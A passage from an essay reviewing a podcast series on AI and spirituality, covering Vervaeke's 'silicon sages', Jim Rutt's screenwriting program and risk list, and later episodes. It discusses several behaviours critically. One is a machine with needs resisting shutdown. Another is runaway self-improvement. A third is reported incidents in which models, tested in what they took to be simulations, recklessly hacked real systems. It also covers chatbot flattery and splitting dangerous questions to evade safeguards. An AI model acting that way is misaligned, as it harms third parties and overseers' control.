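If people do cross those thresholds, Vervaeke doesn't expect programmed rules to hold, since a machine that can remake itself may also remake its rules. He would raise the machines roughly as parents raise children, so that the machines themselves come to care about what is true, good and beautiful. They would then discover that, however powerful they became, they were small beside the complexity of the world, and he hopes this would make them humble. He calls such machines "silicon sages", a name he chose to make clear they would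 not be gods. In the lecture he asked, "What would it be for these machines to flourish for themselves?"

Vervaeke saw three possible results. The machines might become enlightened and help people do the same. They might fail to become enlightened, and people would learn what is special about human beings. He thought the least likely result was that they would become enlightened and leave, as the AI does in the film *Her*. Forall's Artificial Wisdom was meant to restrain AI, whereas Vervaeke wants the powerful system itself to be wise.

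His case that a wise machine would be safe rests on history. Socrates, Jesus and the Buddha cared about others more widely as they grew wiser, and they adapted to whoever they were talking to. A machine with far greater powers of reasoning might also have a far greater capacity for care. But these are a few people who are remembered partly for their compassion, and all of them had human bodies and childhoods. Pageau was also doubtful, because in most traditions the wise are nearly invisible, while these machines would have enormous reach and be products of commercial competition.

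A machine could also be wise and still do things that most people would call unsafe. Suppose it cared about all sentient beings and concluded that it had to shut down the meat industry by force. Vervaeke could answer that a truly wise being would persuade people rather than force them. That may be so, but the answer depends on what counts as "truly" wise, and engineers would need to know beforehand whether the machine they had made met that standard.

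The years before a machine became wise would probably be the most dangerous. Vervaeke would give it needs of its own so that it would care, and a being with needs has a reason to resist being switched off. A half-wise machine with needs could be more dangerous than a program without them. Vervaeke admits that raising children carries no guarantees either. But a badly raised child can usually do only limited damage, and parents don't have to get it right the first time with something stronger than they are.

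*Imagining and building wise machines*, a 2026 opinion article by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, may offer a safer way to use the idea. It defines wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that calculation can't settle, such as knowing the limits of one's knowledge, seeking other perspectives and checking whether a plan's outcome makes sense. An AI medical adviser might detect that a case is unfamiliar and call in a specialist. It wouldn't need a body or a will to live. Johnson and colleagues expect this kind of wisdom to make AI safer, but they warn that ordinary training could produce a system that copies wise decisions without reasoning wisely. They also want institutions to channel AI's behaviour, as governments and markets channel people's. Their more modest proposal seems better because engineers can test for such strategies one at a time and keep the ability to switch the system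 off.

Vervaeke's plan also requires people to become wiser. He argued that developers could easily get intelligence from ordinary human writing, which is full of it, but that wisdom is rare, so people would need more of it before they could offer machines good examples. He expected companies to want this eventually, since irrational machines would make expensive mistakes. Companies may well pay to reduce mistakes, but they can probably do that through better testing, without making the machines wise.

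### Why theology returns

Vervaeke gave three reasons why theology matters for AI. First, if machines are to care about what is good rather than what their users happen to want, somebody has to think about what is ultimately good. He thinks this is a job for theology, and he advised aligning the machines "to God", in a non-theistic sense. Second, he expected people to turn to spirituality to hold on to their humanity, because machines would take over much of what people can put into words, leaving the life of the body and the relation to something ultimate. Third, cults were already forming around AI, and theologians have long experience with idols.

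Pageau thought that people who put AI above themselves would be giving power to the companies that run it. In a survey his daughter received, the Quebec government asked students whether they would confide in an AI counsellor, since it would have no human prejudice. Schindler worried more that people would align themselves with the machines. He pointed out that psychologists had reinterpreted the mind to fit the drugs they had. Wright's ecosystem would run the same risk if its users came to value only the kinds of growth that software can measure.

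By May 2025 Vervaeke's view had changed a little. According to the description of his lecture *What AI Can Never Be* (2025), he now granted that language models show "forms of generalized intelligence", though one chapter is still titled "LLMs and the Illusion of Generalization". He continued to argue that they lack embodiment, care and "participatory knowing", the knowledge that comes from having a place in the world, as a parent or a teacher does. Despite the lecture's title, he claimed only that the current kind of AI cannot produce consciousness, agency or true understanding. Models now carry out long tasks on their own, so the claim about agency holds only if an agent must have something at stake. He still thought that anyone who wants wise machines has to become wiser first.

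## From Jim Rutt to the latest episodes, mid-2023 to 2026

Jim Rutt's episode, the seventh in the series, reached the audio feed on 23 August 2023, according to Podm8. Rutt had run the internet company Network Solutions, sold it at the peak of the dot-com boom and later chaired the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. He and Pascal discussed alignment, seven challenges that AI poses to civilization, AI's effects on human thinking, and screenwriting. Rutt was already using AI to write film scripts.

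### Rutt's script program

Rutt had demonstrated the program twelve weeks earlier, in Clearer Thinking's *Large language models, deep peace, and the meaning crisis* (2023), an interview with Spencer Greenberg. He gave it a short hint about a young man's affair with a married woman, whose husband kills them both. GPT-3.5 expanded the hint into a synopsis, which the program sent back to the model with a request for sixteen scenes. Rutt planned to let a screenwriter edit each scene's summary before the model wrote the dialogue, and to score every character from 1 to 10 on traits such as openness and neuroticism.

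By early 2024 the program worked with eleven models. Rutt estimated that a person could use it to write a script for a two-hour film in about 20 hours instead of 500. The scripts it produced without human help weren't very compelling.

Rutt's view fell between Forall's and Nephew's. He thought language models were probably the biggest innovation since the personal computer, but denied that they were conscious. He called them simple "feed forward" networks, in which signals pass from input to output with almost no loops. He compared them to Broca's area, a brain area involved in producing speech, and expected the most interesting results to come from people who built memory and other kinds of AI around the models. This was a good forecast of the AI agents of 2026. His argument about loops is weaker, because a model reads what it has already written before it adds the next word, and his own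 program fed the model's output back into it. The whole system can therefore have loops that the network lacks, though nobody knows whether such loops matter for consciousness.

The episode appeared during the Hollywood writers' strike, whose demands included limits on AI. Rutt saw his program as an amplifier of human talent, but if his estimate was right, studios could get the same number of scripts for one twenty-fifth of the work. He recognised this problem in commercial art, where he said illustrators had to adopt image generators, serve only the highest-paying clients or leave the business. He called this a multipolar trap, but his own program could put screenwriters in the same position.

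### Runaway machines

The seven challenges have no known written version. The closest match is a list of eight risks that Rutt discussed in early 2024 on his own podcast, The Jim Rutt Show, in the episode *Vance Crowe Interviews Jim Rutt on AI Risk*, though the two lists may differ. The eight risks include a runaway superintelligence, people's misuse of existing AI, and governments that can't keep up.

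Rutt explained the first with the story of the paperclip maximizer, a machine told to make paperclips that kills everyone to turn the Earth into paperclips. He dismissed fixed rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories as a way to protect people. He said a program is a pattern in a computer's memory, and a superintelligent hacker could change it. Vervaeke distrusted programmed rules for a similar reason.

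The danger depends partly on speed. Rutt imagined an AI 1.1 times as smart as a human that designs a successor 1.3 times as smart, which designs one twice as smart, and so on until one is a thousand times as smart. Some people expect this to take hours or days, a scenario known as "FOOM", while others expect years or even centuries. Rutt had never heard a convincing plan for preserving humanity if it happens quickly. He guessed that AI would match humans at almost all tasks in 10 to 20 years.

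By late 2026 there was some evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. METR, an independent evaluator, studied internal data from Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. This is far from a FOOM, and people were still involved in the work. But it makes the centuries-long version hard to believe, unless some obstacle stops the process.

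There were also small examples that year of machines doing damage without malice. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public repository from which programmers download code. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, but still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

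Models from Meta and Google did similar things, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

The incidents resemble the paperclip story in one important way, because the models did what people had asked in a place where nobody wanted it done. They are weak evidence about extinction, since hacking was the assigned task and the companies could stop the tests. Rutt worried about a machine clever enough to defeat any barrier, but these incidents point to a more ordinary danger, that people will leave the barrier open. In October Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

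### Misuse and weak governments

Rutt thought the second risk, bad people with ordinary AI, was scarier in the short term. His examples included China's surveillance system, instructions for biological weapons and a fraud in which an employee wired money to criminals after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. He seems to have meant the fraud against the engineering firm Arup, which lost about $25 million. He advised families to agree on a code word, so that a parent who gets a call about a daughter in jail can check that it is really her.

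He also suggested that the 2024 American presidential election might go to whichever side was better at personalised propaganda. This was probably too early. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* reports that spending on AI-generated ads was more than 3,000 times as high in the 2026 midterms as in 2024, which implies roughly $60,000 in 2024. That count covers any ad made with AI, including ads that show every voter the same thing. Rutt was worried about messages written for one person, which are harder for outsiders to find because nobody else sees them.

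Companies try to stop their models from helping criminals, but Rutt pointed out that someone could split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts and combine the answers by hand. He also disliked many of the restrictions, which he called "nanny rails", because they blocked reasonable requests. He leaned toward open-source models, mostly because he didn't trust a few closed organisations to control the technology. When Greenberg asked whether criminals would use open models, Rutt said he didn't worry about it much. This fits badly with his own list, since a company can watch for suspicious requests on its own servers but not on a model that someone runs at home.

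Rutt answered that nobody could stop the technology anyway. He said the 2023 public letter asking for a six-month pause was like "a mouse pissing on the blade of a bulldozer". He argued that the code was public and a single cryptocurrency millionaire could pay for the training. That was still a fair description of older or smaller models in 2026, but the strongest ones cost far more and came from a few companies, which governments can find and regulate. Rutt also predicted that open models would trail the best closed ones by about six months, and the gap in 2026 was a matter of months. A pause that bound only the leading companies would therefore give the others time to catch up.

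The last item on his list was governance. Rutt had watched members of Congress ask embarrassing questions about social media and didn't expect them to cope with superintelligence. Competition made the problem worse because China might not slow down if the United States did. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed. Trump gave no details. The talks suggest that rivals can at least want a common limit, but they would still face the competitive pressure Rutt described if neither could check what the other was building.

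### A missing episode and Nephew's reply

The feed contains no sixth episode between Vervaeke's in July and Rutt's in August, and its guest is unknown. It may have appeared only as a video. The eighth seems to be *THE SOUL OF A.I. #7.5*, in which Jill Nephew returned two days after Rutt's episode. It is introduced as "the eighth episode", or maybe episode 7.5, and the next one was number 9.

Nephew responded to some of the earlier guests and discussed the problems with scaling, which means improving models by making them larger and training them on more data. Rutt had described one such problem to Greenberg. He roughly estimated that each eightfold increase in resources made a model about two to two and a half times as capable, and joked that someone who kept multiplying by eight would have to turn the whole Earth into a computer. At the lower figure, capability grows with the cube root of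 resources, so a model ten times as capable would need a thousand times the resources. At the higher figure, it would need about 190 times.

These numbers are rough because capability has no agreed unit, and they leave out falling prices. Rutt expected costs to halve every year, and at that rate the same money would buy about a thousand times as much computing after ten years. Developers also found other ways to improve their models, such as training them to reason at length before answering. The objection to scaling was a good reason to doubt that size alone would be enough, but it didn't show that progress would stop.

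### Responsibility, sources and votes

David Swedlow is a coach and a facilitator of Circling, a group practice in which people pay close attention to one another's experience in the moment. According to *SOUL OF A.I. #9 w/ David Swedlow* (October 2023), he and Pascal looked for a path between utopian and dystopian stories about AI. Since even experts had to speculate, they asked what responsibility each person has to think about AI "carefully and creatively".

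This usefully corrects the idea that only engineers are entitled to an opinion. A nurse may know better than any programmer what a hospital would lose if a chatbot answered patients' questions at night. But uncertainty doesn't make everyone's guesses equally good, and a view isn't more likely to be true because it falls between two extremes. Most people can also do little about the largest risks alone. If their responsibility is only to think carefully, companies can carry on as before.

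In the tenth episode, *SOUL OF AI # 10 w/ Speaker John Ash*, the musician and systems-change advocate Ash proposed changes to the technology itself. He and Pascal discussed better ways to link an AI's output to its sources in the training data. Such links could help painters ask for payment when a program imitates their style, or let readers see that a confidently worded medical claim came from an advertisement.

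This is difficult because a language model doesn't normally keep its training texts in labelled files. During training, each text slightly changes a huge number of numerical settings, which later texts change again. In principle, engineers could measure a text's influence by retraining the model without it and comparing the answers. That would be far too expensive for billions of texts, so researchers use approximations. A cheaper method is to have the system search a library when someone asks a question and cite the documents it finds. These citations are easier to check, but they don't show what the model learned in training. Even a perfect method would often show that thousands of writers had each contributed a tiny amount to a sentence, which would make it hard to decide whom to pay.

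Ash also criticised the "morally questionable, implicit goals" behind the development of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The description doesn't name these goals, but replacing paid workers is an obvious candidate. This concern differs from the usual alignment problem because an agent could do exactly what its owner wants and still harm other people.

Ash was more hopeful about voting and government, which he thought AI might help transform. Two years earlier, Gafni and Pascal had worried that algorithms would manipulate voters. A city could, for example, ask 50,000 residents to describe in their own words what they want from a new transport plan and have an AI summarise the answers. Whoever controlled the summary would have a lot of power. Ash's two proposals fit together well because residents could check the summary if every sentence linked to the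 comments behind it.

### Artists, thinkers and shamans

Cris Beasley, a healer and artist who also founded an AI company, appeared in the eleventh episode, which reached the feed on the same day in December 2023 as Ash's. According to My Podcast Data, she and Pascal discussed the narcissistic dynamics behind many modern institutions and how to heal them. The description doesn't explain the connection to AI, but flattery is one possibility. A chatbot trained to win users' approval may praise their bad ideas, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it did this.

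Beasley also distinguished artificial intelligence from augmented intelligence, which usually means technology that makes a person more capable instead of replacing them. Rutt's script program blurs this distinction because it augments the writer who uses it but may replace another writer whom the studio no longer needs. Whether a tool augments or replaces people depends on its design, who owns it, and how much more work there is to do.

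Her most uncomfortable question for the show's community was what would be left for people if AI took over the "synthesizing intelligence" of leading thinkers. Integral theorists specialise in combining ideas from many fields, and language models can do this quickly and cheaply, for example by comparing Buddhist and Christian accounts of the self. But a model can't meditate for someone or repair their marriage, so a community that also teaches practices has less to lose than one that mostly produces theories, which people might no longer want.

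Lee Chazen's episode in May 2024 continued the discussion of art, covering artists and meta-fiction, which is fiction that draws attention to being made up.

The thirteenth and last known numbered episode came out after October 2024. According to the show's Castbox listing, the shaman and spiritual teacher Evelyn Paul gave a shamanic account of what AI is and how it emerged, and described some of the journeys that had shaped her view. A shamanic journey is usually a trance, often with drumming, in which the practitioner seeks out spirits or other sources of guidance. Such a journey might help someone notice a fear or hope about AI that they had ignored. Like Forall's meditation, though, it is weak evidence about AI itself, because no one else can check what the practitioner encountered.

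### The show since 2025

Nephew returned a third time, outside the numbered series, to discuss projection (seeing one's own feelings or wishes in someone else), public identities and doppelgangers in digital spaces that are increasingly easy to manipulate. The episode's description doesn't mention AI, although it jokingly introduces Nephew as a "human woman". The subject suggests two dangers that would fit her earlier worry about sensemaking. A lonely person may project affection onto a chatbot, and a fraudster may use a digital double to impersonate a colleague.

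In 2025, shortly before teaching a course called Integral Theory for Idiots, Pascal published an audio version of his course description alongside alternatives by three free AI services, Claude, DeepSeek and Perplexity. He found the differences in tone very interesting, as well as what the programs "chose" to emphasise. The quotation marks are his, and they suggest that he wasn't ready to credit the programs with real choices. This is one of the few known remarks about AI in Pascal's own words.

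The comparison was too small to show much about the three services, because the same program can produce quite different descriptions on different days. Pascal could have asked each one for twenty descriptions and had listeners sort them without knowing where they came from. If they could, the services would have recognisable styles. Another good test of Beasley's question would have been whether students preferred his version.

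Most of the show's other conversations that year were on other subjects, including gender, Buddhist philosophy and the metacrisis. By mid-February 2026 it had been renamed The Integral Stage Expanded Universe, and its Apple Podcasts page listed recent episodes on spiritual wholeness and a memoir of illness. The new description presents the show as an archive that "does not endorse or flinch from anyone willing to speak convivially" and does not aim to provide "safe, curated, or validated individuals or ideas". This policy allows for both Forall and Nephew, but listeners have to check what guests say for themselves.

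According to a later version of the same page, Beasley returned on 15 February 2026 to discuss alternative sensemaking and the practices that help her live creatively. Her biography still mentioned her AI company, but AI wasn't the main subject. No episode about AI from late 2025 or 2026 has turned up, nor has any recent statement by Pascal about AI.
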